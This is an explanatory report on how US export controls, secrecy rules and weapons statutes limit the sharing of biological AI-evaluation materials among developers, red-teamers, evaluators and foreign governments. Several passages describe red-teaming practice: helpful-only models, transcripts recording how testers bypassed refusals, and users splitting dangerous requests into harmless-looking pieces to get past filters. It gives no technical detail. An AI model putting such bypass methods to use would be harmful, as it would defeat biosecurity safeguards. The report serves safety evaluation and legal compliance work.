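# Legal limits on sharing sensitive technical information with AI developers and model testers

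## What information do AI developers and testers need to exchange?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release to learn whether they could help someone make a biological weapon, and build safeguards to prevent it. A software company can't do either job alone. Biologists have to explain what is actually dangerous, testers have to read the model's answers, and governments may have information about threats that no one else has. Export-control law, government secrecy rules and criminal statutes on weapons all limit who may receive this information. Most of these rules predate the testing of chatbots for biological knowledge, and it is partly unclear how they apply to it.

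Suppose a US company wants a British virologist to check whether its new model gives dangerous help. She needs the company's test questions, the answers it counts as correct, and the model's replies, probably from a version that does not refuse. She also needs earlier testers' notes on how they got past the model's refusals. Sending her this material in London is an export, and US law can also treat showing it to her in San Francisco as an export to Britain (a "deemed export"). Whether the company needs permission depends on what the material contains. Much of biology needs none because it is already public, and the Commerce Department's rules often require none for citizens of close allies. Some material does need permission, and Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, say that getting it takes a month or more, while competition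 pushes developers to finish testing within weeks.

The company in this case is the *developer*, a company or laboratory that builds an AI model. The virologist is an *evaluator*, someone inside or outside the developer who measures what a model can do. If she tries to get harmful answers from the model to find its weaknesses, she is also a *red-teamer*. *Safeguards* are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals, filters and limits on access. An *export*, in this body of law, is a transfer of goods, software or information to another country or, in the case of a deemed export, to a foreign person in the home country. A *licence* is a government's permission to make specified exports to specified recipients.

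### How a biological evaluation runs

Evaluators start by choosing a threat, because helping a student reproduce a known weapon is a different problem from helping a well-funded team invent a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model, released with two levels of safeguards) separates the two. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and protections. Anthropic says a model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon of this kind. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" thresholds divide capabilities in a broadly similar way.

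Developers and testers also need to exchange the test questions, with a reference answer for each. For one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), scientists with doctorates wrote down laboratory procedures they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. They then introduced realistic errors and asked what had gone wrong, which gave 156 questions on 52 procedures, none of them available online. OpenAI wanted unpublished material so that a model could not have memorised the answers. But US export rules exempt information largely because it is public, so a good test question tends to fall outside that exemption. Most such questions are probably too ordinary for export law to control, but the developer still has to check.

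Evaluators then probe the model with scripts and in long conversations. They often use a "helpful-only" version, which has no trained refusals, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly. For example, on a 60-question test that OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, Astra scored 63%, or 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. Evaluators also record how easily they can bypass the safeguards, as Bloomfield and colleagues describe, so the transcripts may contain both dangerous answers and instructions for obtaining more.

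A script can mark multiple-choice questions, but experts need to grade open conversations. Anthropic's experts scored these conversations for feasibility, from 0 to 3, and for *uplift*, from 0 to 4, which is how much the model adds to what a person could do with public sources. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift score of 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemistry experts placed it near a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. When graders disagree that much, the result can depend on who they are, which is one reason to worry about rules that reduce the number of available graders.

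Expert scores measure uplift indirectly. A more direct measure compares people who have the model with people who don't. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, with 527 non-expert participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Registrants reported their citizenship, which export restrictions depend on. One group planned an imaginary attack using only ordinary internet search, another used a pre-release model from the start, and a third planned without the model and then revised with it. Experts graded each plan four to six times without knowing whether the model had helped.

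The study counted uplift as material only if the rise in a score was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the score's range, for both new and revised plans. It found no material uplift in biology, although experts rated 19% of the model's biological instruction as expert-level or better. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are informed guesses about what would have worked.

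The evaluator or developer then writes a report, usually in more than one version. Anthropic publishes its wider risk report with redactions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that outside auditors give full reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and summaries or redacted copies to everyone else.

The last step is building and retesting safeguards, which takes nearly as much sensitive knowledge as the testing did. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists the main methods: removing dangerous material from training data, training the model to refuse, automatically filtering questions and answers, and verifying users. To build a filter, someone has to write down what it should block. If the rules are too broad, the filter blocks legitimate scientists, and if they are too narrow, a patient user can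 get around it by splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces. After finding uplift in the radiological scenarios, the developer in the study by Gupta and colleagues trained the model on examples aimed at the specific weakness and updated its content filter. Scores were below the thresholds when the test was repeated.

The documents accumulate along the way, and few of the people who need them work in the same organisation.

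| Step | Documents | Who needs to see them |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a threat | Threat description; attack scenarios | Developer's safety staff, biosecurity advisers, question writers |
| Writing questions | Question sets; reference answers; marking schemes | Authors, peer reviewers, graders, engineers who run the test |
| Probing the model | Prompts, including those that defeated refusals; transcripts | Red-teamers, graders, safeguard engineers |
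| Expert grading | Scores and written comments | Developer's risk staff, outside reviewers |
| Comparing people with and without the model | Participants' plans; scores; statistical analysis | Graders, study designers, developer's risk staff |
| Writing the report | Full report; redacted version | Executives, boards and government testers for the full report; the public for the redacted one |
| Building and retesting safeguards | Filter rules; training examples; retest results | Safeguard engineers, specialist contractors, red-teamers |

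### Three flows of information

Developers need governments and outside experts to tell them which threats are realistic and what a dangerous answer would look like. Scientists supply some of this information. For one of Astra's newer tests, an academic collaborator gave OpenAI an unpublished set of laboratory measurements, and OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts before setting provisional pass marks for that test and two others. Governments may know more about actual weapons programmes and plots, but some of that knowledge is classified, meaning that the government has formally marked it secret and shows it only to people who have security clearance and need to see it. A developer without such people may test for the wrong thing and have no way to find out.

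Most of the documents in the table pass among **the developer, its red-teamers and its evaluators**. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested several pre-release versions of Astra for OpenAI, including a helpful-only one, and ran its capability tests with the production filters switched off. Even a small study can involve several organisations. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises an earlier Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic found the participants through two contracting firms, SepalAI and Mercor, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. At each handover, somebody has to ask who the recipient is and what the file contains.

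Developers also need to send some information back to governments. The US government's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Britain's is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists a round of red-teaming with CAISI among its biological tests. Sending the same results to UK AISI would be legally different, because a US company would then be exporting them to a foreign government. Developers may also want to warn governments about misuse they see after release. The Frontier Model Forum favours secure networks for such warnings, but notes that their users would have to work within legal, privacy and commercial limits.

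### Why the question has become pressing

In June 2025 OpenAI executives said they expected upcoming models to reach the company's high-risk tier for biology (Fortune, 2025). Both leading US developers now treat their strongest released models as past the lower of their two thresholds. Astra scored 56% on a set of virology questions from SecureBio, on which 36 virology experts averaged 22%. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on Anthropic's version of the test. It also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on Anthropic's two longer virology tasks, above the company's 0.80 mark for each.

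OpenAI calls its "High" rating a precaution and says further laboratory studies could change it. Astra passed three of the four tests for that level, but two of those three may be saturated, meaning models now score too well for the tests to tell them apart. Anthropic likewise says it is hard to be fully confident that a model has crossed CB-1. Neither company thinks its model has reached the upper threshold.

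Sensitive information matters most at the upper threshold. Once models do well on ordinary expert questions, evaluators need harder ones, which come from unpublished data and scarce specialists. OpenAI has already retired two of its tests for the Critical level and added three that use unpublished experimental results. Anthropic's case that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 relies heavily on mistakes that experts caught, such as misreported findings that only someone who knows the field would notice. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for that judgement and concluded that most of it depends on human red-teaming. Many of the best people for this work are not American, and Bloomfield and colleagues point to Canada, the UK and the EU.

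Not every release requires a full exchange of information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the company may skip costly work such as uplift trials when a model does not advance the frontier. Legal delays therefore probably matter most for the few models where the outcome of such testing is uncertain.

### Which laws restrict which flow

The two main sets of US export controls are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses, and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items and information about them. How both apply depends on what the information is and who receives it. Secrecy rules depend on whether a government has classified the information and whether the recipient has clearance. Weapons statutes depend mainly on what a person does and why.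 Foreign law can apply at the same time as American law. For example, if the British virologist emails her own unpublished notes from London to the US developer, British export rules govern that message.

| Body of law | Flow it restricts | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| US export control: EAR | Exchange among developer, red-teamers and evaluators when a recipient is foreign; results sent to foreign governments | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce Department; the Justice Department prosecutes crimes |
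| US export control: ITAR | The same flows, where the information concerns military items | Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), State Department; the Justice Department prosecutes crimes |
| US secrecy rules | Government to developer; cleared staff to uncleared colleagues | The agencies that hold the classified information; the Justice Department prosecutes crimes |
| US criminal statutes on biological weapons | No single flow: they punish work on weapons and some kinds of help to people who intend to use them | The FBI investigates and the Justice Department prosecutes |
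| Foreign export, secrecy and weapons law | Information that leaves another country, including experts' contributions to a US developer; testing done abroad | Each country's licensing, customs, security and prosecuting authorities |

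## Which biological information do US export controls cover?

US export controls are long but cover relatively little of biology. The EAR restricts unpublished know-how for developing or producing pathogens, toxins and genetic material on a Commerce Department list. The ITAR restricts information about biological agents with certain military modifications. Both exempt public information, but evaluators' documents are usually confidential and sometimes concern the listed agents.

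The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to nearly everything in the United States and nearly everything of US origin abroad. Most of it needs no licence. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the Commerce Control List are labelled "EAR99", and exporters can send them to most recipients without a licence. Whether a biological document needs a licence therefore depends mainly on whether an entry on the list covers it.

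### Listed agents and the know-how to make them

Entry 1C351 covers human and animal pathogens and toxins, with separate paragraphs for viruses, bacteria, toxins and fungi. Nearly all the names come from a list kept by the Australia Group, an informal group of 43 governments that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological items. The current edition of the group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) dates from 27 March. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) explained that the exceptions are in paragraph 1C351.b.

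Entry 1C351 lists agents and toxins by name, and the names are sometimes very specific. A guide by MIT (2026) numbers the viruses in the entry's first paragraph up to 58 and puts two subtypes of tick-borne encephalitis virus in different paragraphs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) added one toxin, neosaxitoxin, and replaced "botulinum toxins" with "botulinum neurotoxins". The entry doesn't cover an unlisted agent, however dangerous it is. It covers a listed toxin only as a deliberately isolated preparation, not in contaminated food or a medical specimen.

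Entry 1C353 extends control to genetic material from listed agents and to modified organisms that contain it. According to a January 2023 university copy of the entry (UCCS's *Genetic Elements & Genetically-modified Organisms*), any gene specific to a listed virus is controlled, but a gene from a listed bacterium or fungus is controlled only if it is also a significant hazard to human, animal or plant health, or could give an organism the ability to cause disease or increase that ability. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2018) clarified that an inactivated organism counts as a genetic element if someone could still recover its nucleic acids.

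These two entries cover known threats better than new ones. A novel organism with genes from a listed virus falls under 1C353, but one made entirely from unlisted material may fall under neither entry. This gap matters most for tests at the developers' upper thresholds, which concern weapons that nobody has listed yet.

Both entries concern materials, and entry 1E001 controls the related know-how. According to a copy in *Classification Details*, it covers technology for the "development" or "production" of most items in group 1C, including those in 1C351 and 1C353. It omits "use", which the EAR defines with terms such as operation, installation, maintenance and repair that fit machines better than microbes. Know-how about what to do with an agent after making it therefore seems to fall outside 1E001, though the ITAR or the EAR's rules on helping weapons programmes may cover it.

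The Bureau of Industry and Security defines *technology* as information "necessary" for developing, producing or using an item. Both a written protocol and a spoken correction on a video call can be technology. Know-how for modifying an existing item counts as know-how for developing a new one. But the control list covers only technology that is *required* for a listed item, under a rule reproduced in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*.

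The agency explains "required" using the example of a product that the list controls if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Technologies A, B and C let a manufacturer reach 399 MHz, and adding D and E takes the product past 400 MHz. Only D and E are required, because they are "peculiarly responsible" for the product reaching the threshold. In a note on a related term, the agency describes being peculiarly responsible as having a "direct and proximate causal relationship that is central or special".

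The clock speed example has to be adapted for viruses, whose entries give no performance figure. In such cases, the agency takes the controlled characteristic from the ordinary meaning of the item's description. For a military aircraft, any technology peculiar to making it "for military use" counts, "regardless of significance". By the same reasoning, 1E001 would cover even a small detail that matters only for a listed agent, but not sterile technique, ordinary cell culture or most other skills that a graduate student learns, because none of them is peculiar to such an agent.

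Many laboratory methods work on both a listed virus and its harmless relatives. Such a method can still be controlled despite its innocent uses, because required technology "may be shared by different products". It takes judgement to decide how closely a method must be linked to the listed virus, and the agency's examples, which come from electronics and aviation, don't help much.

The list also covers some biological software. In 2021 the agency added programs for DNA-synthesis machines that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List*). An evaluator who gives a model such a program has to check that entry too.

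### When an agent becomes a military item

Category XIV of the ITAR's Munitions List covers chemical and biological agents. Rensselaer's *Export Controlled Materials*, a university guidance page, quotes an older version of the biological paragraph, which covered agents "specifically developed, configured, adapted, or modified" to increase their capability to cause casualties, degrade equipment or damage crops. That test depended on purpose, but the State Department rewrote the category in 2016 to depend more on effect. Broadly, the newer text covers certain named agents with artificial genetic changes, and agents from the Commerce list in certain physical forms, where the change would foreseeably make the agent more persistent, easier to spread or harder to defend against.

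Information about the same organism can therefore fall under either the EAR or the ITAR. The anthrax bacterium is on the Commerce list as 1C351.c.1, and the EAR covers know-how for producing the ordinary organism. Bloomfield and colleagues give methods for weaponising anthrax spores as an example of what the ITAR might control instead.

The ITAR restricts *technical data*, which Bloomfield and colleagues describe as any information required for the design, development, production or operation of a defence article (the ITAR's term for a military item). Unlike 1E001, this definition includes operation. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* adds that the definition depends on what the information is for, regardless of whether a human engineer or an AI model produced it. The item probably doesn't have to exist, since design comes before production.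 So an evaluator can't assume that a conversation is outside the ITAR just because the weapon discussed is imaginary.

It is less clear how much of this information an evaluation would involve. A lawyer writing in *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk*, an older forum post, thought that the Munitions List is read fairly narrowly in practice and that most technology without military funding falls outside it. But tests by the Law Reform Institute, reported by Just Security, offer some evidence that ordinary use of a model can produce technical data. Working with an expert who had analysed such cases for the State Department, the institute asked plain questions of models from four US developers, and every model produced probable technical data in at least one Munitions List category. The institute keeps the categories secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include biology.

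### What the exclusions leave out

Under the EAR, unclassified information is "published", and therefore exempt, once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* lists open subscriptions, public libraries, open conferences and public websites as examples. Paywalled information still counts if anybody may subscribe. A draft sent to co-authors, editors or journal reviewers is also exempt if the author intends the information to become public once the journal accepts it. A classified document doesn't qualify, even if it leaks online.

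The EAR also excludes the results of "fundamental research", which is research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* warns that the exclusion doesn't automatically extend to proprietary information that researchers receive. The results themselves become subject to the EAR if a researcher or company decides to keep them restricted.

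That rule applies to a common practice in AI testing. The unpublished measurements that OpenAI used to test Astra are the kind of data that start out as fundamental research. If a scientist agrees not to publish such data, they lose the exclusion until the restriction ends. They keep it if a sponsor only checks a draft for its own trade secrets or briefly delays publication to protect a patent. There is no similar exception for a private sponsor's right to withhold findings because they are dangerous.

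The ITAR's exclusions are similar to the EAR's but narrower in places. UIDP's *Contract Accord 7* notes that the ITAR's "public domain" exclusion includes fundamental research. The EAR has a separate exclusion for fundamental research.

| Point of comparison | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| What makes information public | Availability to the public without restrictions on passing it on, by any route | Release through particular channels that the regulations name, such as bookshops and public libraries |
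| Posting on a public website | Enough, expressly | Doubtful: some information passes the EAR's test and fails this one |
| Whose research qualifies | Anybody's, if the results are free for publication | University research whose results are ordinarily published |
| General science | Outside 1E001 unless it is "required" for a listed item; teaching in a university's catalogue courses is also exempt | Exempt as general scientific principles |

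The third row matters because AI developers aren't universities. A developer's own scientists can do fundamental research under the EAR, but probably not under the ITAR as Just Security describes it. The two sets of definitions have developed separately. When the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) rewrote the Commerce Department's definitions, the State Department was planning a separate proposal on "technical data", "public domain" and fundamental research.

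A confidential test report usually falls outside all of these exclusions. The developer limits who may read it, so it isn't published or in the public domain. The developer also intends to keep at least part of it restricted, so that part isn't fundamental research. If the developer later releases a redacted version, only the unredacted text becomes public.

Failing the exclusions still doesn't make the report controlled. *Part 734* puts information outside the EAR if it doesn't meet the definition of technology. Most of a typical report consists of scores, grading methods and judgements about risk, none of which anyone needs to produce a pathogen. The passages that could be controlled, often in an appendix, are those that reproduce the model's answers or the correct answers.

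The exclusions also create an awkward incentive. A dangerous answer key is no longer subject to the EAR once someone publishes it, but it remains subject to them if the developer keeps it secret, as any biosecurity adviser would want. An official answer formerly printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) concerned a scientist whose grant required government clearance before publication. Publishing her paper would remove it from the EAR even if she breached that condition, though she might face penalties under other laws.

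### How a lawyer classifies a document

The official order of review starts with the ITAR. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 774*, if the Munitions List describes an item, there is no need to look at the Commerce list at all. For a biological document, a compliance lawyer would ask roughly these questions:

1. Does the document contain information that someone would need to make, modify or operate something? If it contains only scores and opinions, it is neither technology nor technical data.
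2. Does the Munitions List describe that thing? If so, the ITAR applies, unless the information is in the public domain or is general science.
3. If the ITAR doesn't apply, is the information published, or the result of fundamental research? If so, the EAR doesn't apply either.
4. Does the information concern an agent, toxin or genetic element in 1C351 or 1C353, and is it "required" for developing or producing it? If so, it falls under 1E001. If not, the lawyer checks the other entries, and what remains is EAR99.
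5. Who will receive it? The need for a licence depends on the answer.

The lawyer has to do this passage by passage, because "required" covers only part of the technology. Sometimes the easiest solution is to cut two paragraphs and send the rest.

In doubtful cases, developers can ask BIS for a classification or advisory opinion, and can ask DDTC to decide whether an item belongs on the Munitions List. The order matters because a BIS classification doesn't establish that an item is subject to the EAR. A developer that asks only BIS could therefore receive a classification for an item that DDTC controls.

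Four documents from an ordinary evaluation show how the questions work.

A journal article that any subscriber can read counts as published, so a faithful summary only repeats published contents, even if the article concerns a listed virus. The exclusion for published information doesn't cover anything the summariser adds. If she notes that one step fails in practice and explains how she fixed it, the fix is her own unpublished know-how, and the lawyer has to classify it separately.

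**A private answer key on producing a listed agent** is the clearest EAR case of the four, though most answer keys in AI testing are milder. Nothing in it concerns military modification, so the lawyer moves to the EAR. Because the key is private, the published exclusion doesn't cover anything in it that isn't available elsewhere. The key is about production, and the agent is in 1C351. Its general laboratory steps are probably not "required", but any step peculiar to that agent probably is, and would then fall under 1E001.

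A grader's comment that only marks a model's answer wrong, or gives it one point out of three, doesn't help a reader produce anything, but a comment that supplies the right step might. Suppose the model's answer about a listed agent contains a serious mistake. The transcript alone may not be "technology", since wrong instructions are hardly "necessary" for producing anything. Once the grader's correction is added, the transcript may fall under 1E001. A correction taken from a textbook is public, but one based on the grader's own lab experience probably isn't.

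To decide whether the transcript contains controlled technology, the developer needs to know whether the model was right, which is what it hired the grader to determine. If the best grader is foreign, the developer may have to classify the transcript before sharing it with the grader, even though it needs the grader's help to do so. Just Security estimates that such determinations typically take hours of expert work, and an evaluation can produce many transcripts.

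A report on military modification of an agent is assessed under the ITAR first, and the analysis may end there. If Category XIV covers the modification and the report explains how to do it, the explanation is technical data unless it is already in the public domain. An executive can learn what she needs from a statement that the model "gave a detailed and largely correct answer on modification", which leaves out the technical data. A history of an old weapons programme drawn from library books would also be outside the ITAR, to the extent that it repeats what the books say.

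### Do assembled public facts become controlled?

An evaluator can collect forty published facts about a listed agent, decide which papers to believe where they conflict, and arrange the information in a usable order. The resulting document is not public, even though every fact in it is. Many test materials and many model answers are compilations of this kind.

Bloomfield and colleagues think such a document may be controlled. They argue that a model trained only on public data can still generate combinations and insights that go beyond any single source, and that these may be new controlled information. Just Security makes the same argument about scattered facts that a model turns into structured guidance. It adds that an answer written for one person isn't available to the public, even if the facts in it are. This reasoning has a good basis in the definitions, which classify information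 by what it is necessary for. Somebody trying to produce a biological agent may have all forty facts and still not know which ones to trust or what to do first. If so, the selection and order of the facts are themselves necessary information that nobody has published.

These two sources aren't independent of each other. Two of the three people who wrote the first run the Law Reform Institute, and the second reports the institute's own testing and argues on its behalf. Neither cites a ruling in which either agency adopts the argument.

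The text of the EAR gives some support to the opposing view, that a collection of published information is not controlled. In the section on published information, the Commerce Department wrote express exceptions to keep some published material under control, including some encryption software and files that let a machine make a gun, but it wrote none for collections. The government has written such a rule elsewhere. The 2009 executive order on classified information allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that the items don't reveal separately.

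Controlling information because of its arrangement alone would also create practical problems. Every unpublished literature review on a listed pathogen could be controlled technology, as could a student's notes. A professor might need to check export rules before emailing a reading summary to a foreign doctoral student. It seems unlikely that anyone intended this, and the exemptions for teaching and for drafts meant for journals suggest the opposite.

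Neither point quite settles the matter. The express exceptions cover material that is available to the public, and the dispute is about whether the assembled document is. The literature-review objection is stronger, but it mostly shows that arranging public information isn't always enough to bring it under the controls. A list of abstracts and a tested sequence of steps both arrange existing information, but only the tested sequence would save a weapon-maker much work.

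BIS and DDTC have not specified exactly which biological information the controls cover. Just Security found no authoritative guidance from either agency on how the controls apply to AI outputs, where the question arises most often.

The most defensible test is probably whether a reader would learn anything from the document that she couldn't learn from the public sources taken together. If the document adds only convenience, the published exclusion should hold. If the author has resolved contradictions or filled gaps from her own experience, those additions are new information, and they fall under 1E001 if they are "required" for a listed agent. This reading fits the EAR's focus on the responsible "portion" of the technology. But it is an interpretation, and a cautious lawyer at a company that risks large penalties may treat the whole document as controlled.

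A developer can narrow the problem by having authors cite a public source for each statement in an answer key. This makes unsourced statements easy to find, but it won't show whether the order of the steps is new.

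## When does showing information to a foreign colleague need a licence?

If a US developer shows a controlled document to a foreign colleague, export law treats this as an export to the colleague's country, even if they share an office in San Francisco. Under the EAR, the developer usually needs no licence if the colleague comes from an Australia Group country. Under the ITAR, the developer needs permission for nearly every foreign recipient, including Canadians and Britons. These rules matter only for the few passages that a lawyer has classified as controlled.

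### What counts as a release

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines a deemed export as releasing or otherwise transferring "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Technology is released when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals it to her, or when someone exchanges it with her in speech or writing. CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal regulations, gives a demonstration and an oral briefing as examples, and Boston College's *Key Definitions* adds site visits. In an AI evaluation, a release could happen when a grader reads an answer key, a red-teamer shares her screen, or a virologist explains in a meeting why the fourth step in the model's answer would fail.

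Letting a foreign colleague inspect material needs a licence only if the inspection reveals controlled technology. A colleague who sees just a page of scores, or the name of a folder she never opens, has learned nothing controlled. Under the EAR, sending or storing unclassified technology abroad doesn't count as an export if the file stays encrypted from sender to recipient, the encryption meets a federal standard or works equally well, and the company doesn't intentionally store the file in one of a group of restricted countries. A foreign systems administrator can therefore manage encrypted files that she can't decrypt. But a manager who sends her the password, knowing that she will use it to open a controlled file, needs the same permission as for sending her the file itself.

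The ITAR is at least as broad on this point. According to the eCFR, a US person needs a licence to disclose technical data to a foreign person orally, visually or in a document, however the data is transmitted, unless an exemption applies.

These rules restrict what a foreign expert receives more than what she contributes. If a Canadian scientist in San Francisco writes an answer key from her own knowledge, nobody has released anything to her. If an American colleague corrects the key from his own unpublished work and sends it back, he has released information to her. If she then explains the key to a Brazilian colleague, that is also a release, because the rules cover releases from one foreign person to another.

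Taking an item out of the United States "in any manner" is also an export under the EAR, so an American who flies to Brazil with an unencrypted controlled file on her laptop has exported it to Brazil, even if no Brazilian reads it.

### Who is foreign, and from which country

BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* apply the rule to every foreign national in the United States except those who have become US citizens, hold a green card (permanent residence), or have protected status as refugees or asylees. Everyone else is a foreign person, including students, tourists, diplomats and "technical experts". A work visa does not exempt its holder, however long they have lived in the country.

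The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* counts a company incorporated in the United States as a US person and one that is neither incorporated nor organised to do business there as a foreign person. If a developer hires an American consultancy to grade transcripts, sending them to the consultancy isn't an export. But if the consultancy gives them to a French biologist on its staff, that is a deemed export to France. The developer therefore has to find out who at the consultancy will read the transcripts, as well as which company it is contracting with.

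The EAR and the ITAR assign countries to people differently. Under the EAR, a release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If the person is a citizen of one foreign country and a permanent resident of another, BIS's general policy is to use whichever status they obtained last. A Brazilian who later became a permanent resident of Canada therefore counts as Canadian.

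Under the ITAR, a release to a foreign person counts as an export to every country where that person holds or has ever held citizenship, or now holds permanent residency, according to CustomsMobile's May 2025 copy of the regulation. An earlier citizenship still counts even if the person has renounced it or gained a new one.

Universities don't all describe the ITAR rule the same way. Boston College repeats the regulation, which counts past and current citizenships, but the University of Pittsburgh says that DDTC looks at a person's country of birth and all her current citizenships. The two versions give the same answer for most people. They differ for somebody who was born in Iran to British parents and never had Iranian citizenship, because only Pittsburgh's version makes a release to her an export to Iran. They also differ for somebody who gave up a citizenship she acquired through a parent,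 which only the regulation counts. The regulation is the law, so a developer should follow its wording, though a foreign birthplace would be a sensible reason to ask about past citizenship.

Neither rule measures risk very well. The EAR rule is easy to apply but leaves out ties to a country that a person left recently. The ITAR rule covers those ties, along with many that ended in childhood. Neither rule applies to US permanent residents, so a Chinese citizen with a green card can read either kind of document without a licence, while a Canadian who has worked for the developer for ten years on temporary visas needs one to read the ITAR document.

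### Routes under the EAR

For most listed pathogens and toxins, the developer needs no licence if the recipient's country belongs to the Australia Group. Until December 2023, exporters needed a licence for these agents and the related technology for every destination, including the group's members, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS issues three new rules to ease certain export licensing requirements*. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed the requirement for members because it judged their own export controls effective, and it presented the change as part of a wider effort to loosen licensing for allies and partners. The change took effect on the day it was published, and a later administration could presumably reverse it as quickly.

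The regulations show this difference in numbered columns on a country chart. *Control Policy*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), puts most of the biological entries under "CB Column 2" (CB means chemical and biological), which requires a licence for every country outside the Australia Group. BIS keeps two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, under "CB Column 1", which requires a licence for every country, "including Australia, Canada, and the United Kingdom". Column 1 also covers the toxins' genetic elements and technology for producing or disposing of them.

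Showing a British grader an answer key about producing ricin requires a licence, but showing them one about producing Nipah virus doesn't. This is strange if the aim is to withhold the most dangerous knowledge, since Nipah, unlike ricin, can spread from person to person. Even if the team comes from allied countries, the developer can't assume that the same rule covers all the biology in an evaluation.

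If the chart requires a licence, the developer can look for a licence exception, which BIS's *License Exceptions* describes as an authorisation to export, under stated conditions, an item that would otherwise need a licence. The most relevant is Licence Exception GOV. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, a company can use it to send controlled technology to a foreign ministry, agency or international organisation that is working with the United States or an allied government on counterproliferation or biodefence. The technology has to be for that government's official use. BIS's *Chemical and Biological Controls*, an archived page from 2013, confirms that the exception can apply to items controlled for chemical and biological reasons.

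GOV could help a developer send results about ricin to UK AISI, which is part of the British government. It is less useful for sending them to a private British firm, because official use excludes commercial use. It probably doesn't cover sharing them with a Brazilian scientist on the developer's staff, because that scientist doesn't work for any government.

The remaining option is an individual licence. BIS reviews applications case by case and refuses one if it judges that the export would materially help somebody to develop, make, stockpile or use a chemical or biological weapon. It considers the stated end use, the recipient country's record on proliferation, whether the recipient can store the material securely, and the risk that somebody will divert it. A scientist who will grade transcripts on a locked-down computer, for a company trying to prevent misuse, looks like a good candidate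 on most of these factors. However, BIS's stated policy is to deny applications for items bound for Russia or Belarus.

A licence can last several years. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that BIS can authorise repeated transfers to specified foreign parties, so a developer doesn't have to apply before each disclosure. This suits a company with a stable team, but it suits testing less well when the company brings in a new specialist halfway through or a model produces information that nobody described in the application.

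### Passing information on abroad

US controls still apply after a document reaches an ally. If a British testing firm receives US technology and shows it to an employee from a third country, that is a "deemed reexport". BIS's *Deemed exports* gives the example of a firm in country A that has to obtain any licence needed before it gives the technology to a worker from country B who is not a permanent employee.

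The rules are less strict for regular staff. *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lets a foreign company share technology that it lawfully received with an employee from a third country if it has procedures to prevent diversion and meets one of several further conditions. One is that the host government has given the employee a security clearance. Another is that the company screens her for contacts with countries under US arms restrictions, has her sign a non-disclosure agreement, and keeps records for at least five years. Regular travel to such a country or continuing business there creates a presumption that she might divert the technology. China is one of these countries, so a scientist who often attends conferences there could have trouble passing the screening.

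Under this provision, a British testing firm that employs the Brazilian scientist full time in London may be able to show her the EAR document without a US licence, after screening her. But a US developer that employs her in San Francisco needs a licence to show her the same document, because the provision covers only entities outside the United States.

The advantage does not apply to short engagements. A "permanent and regular employee" must be employed for at least a year, or be a long-term contractor who works full time and exclusively for the firm at places the firm assigns. A university virologist who spends two weeks grading transcripts is neither. AI evaluators often need this kind of help because few firms can keep a specialist in every family of viruses on staff.

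### Routes under the ITAR

Bloomfield and colleagues explain that, under the ITAR, DDTC must authorise virtually every export of controlled technical data to a foreign person. The ITAR has no general permission for Australia Group countries like the one in the EAR. A developer also generally has to register with DDTC before applying for authorisation, and an AI company without defence business may never have registered.

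For a foreign employee in the United States, the developer would normally apply for an individual licence that names the employee and describes the data. A *technical assistance agreement* suits a longer collaboration with a foreign organisation. This is a contract under which a US company discloses technical data or provides military-related assistance. It must state who will take part and what they will share, and the parties can't start work under it until DDTC approves it. DDTC can also authorise several years of transfers to named parties, but the developer still has to predict what kinds of data the testing will produce.

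ITAR exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia let companies exchange many kinds of military technology without individual licences. The State Department widened the exemptions for Britain and Australia in 2024 to support the AUKUS defence partnership. But the exemptions exclude listed technologies, which Bloomfield and colleagues say include controlled information about biological agents.

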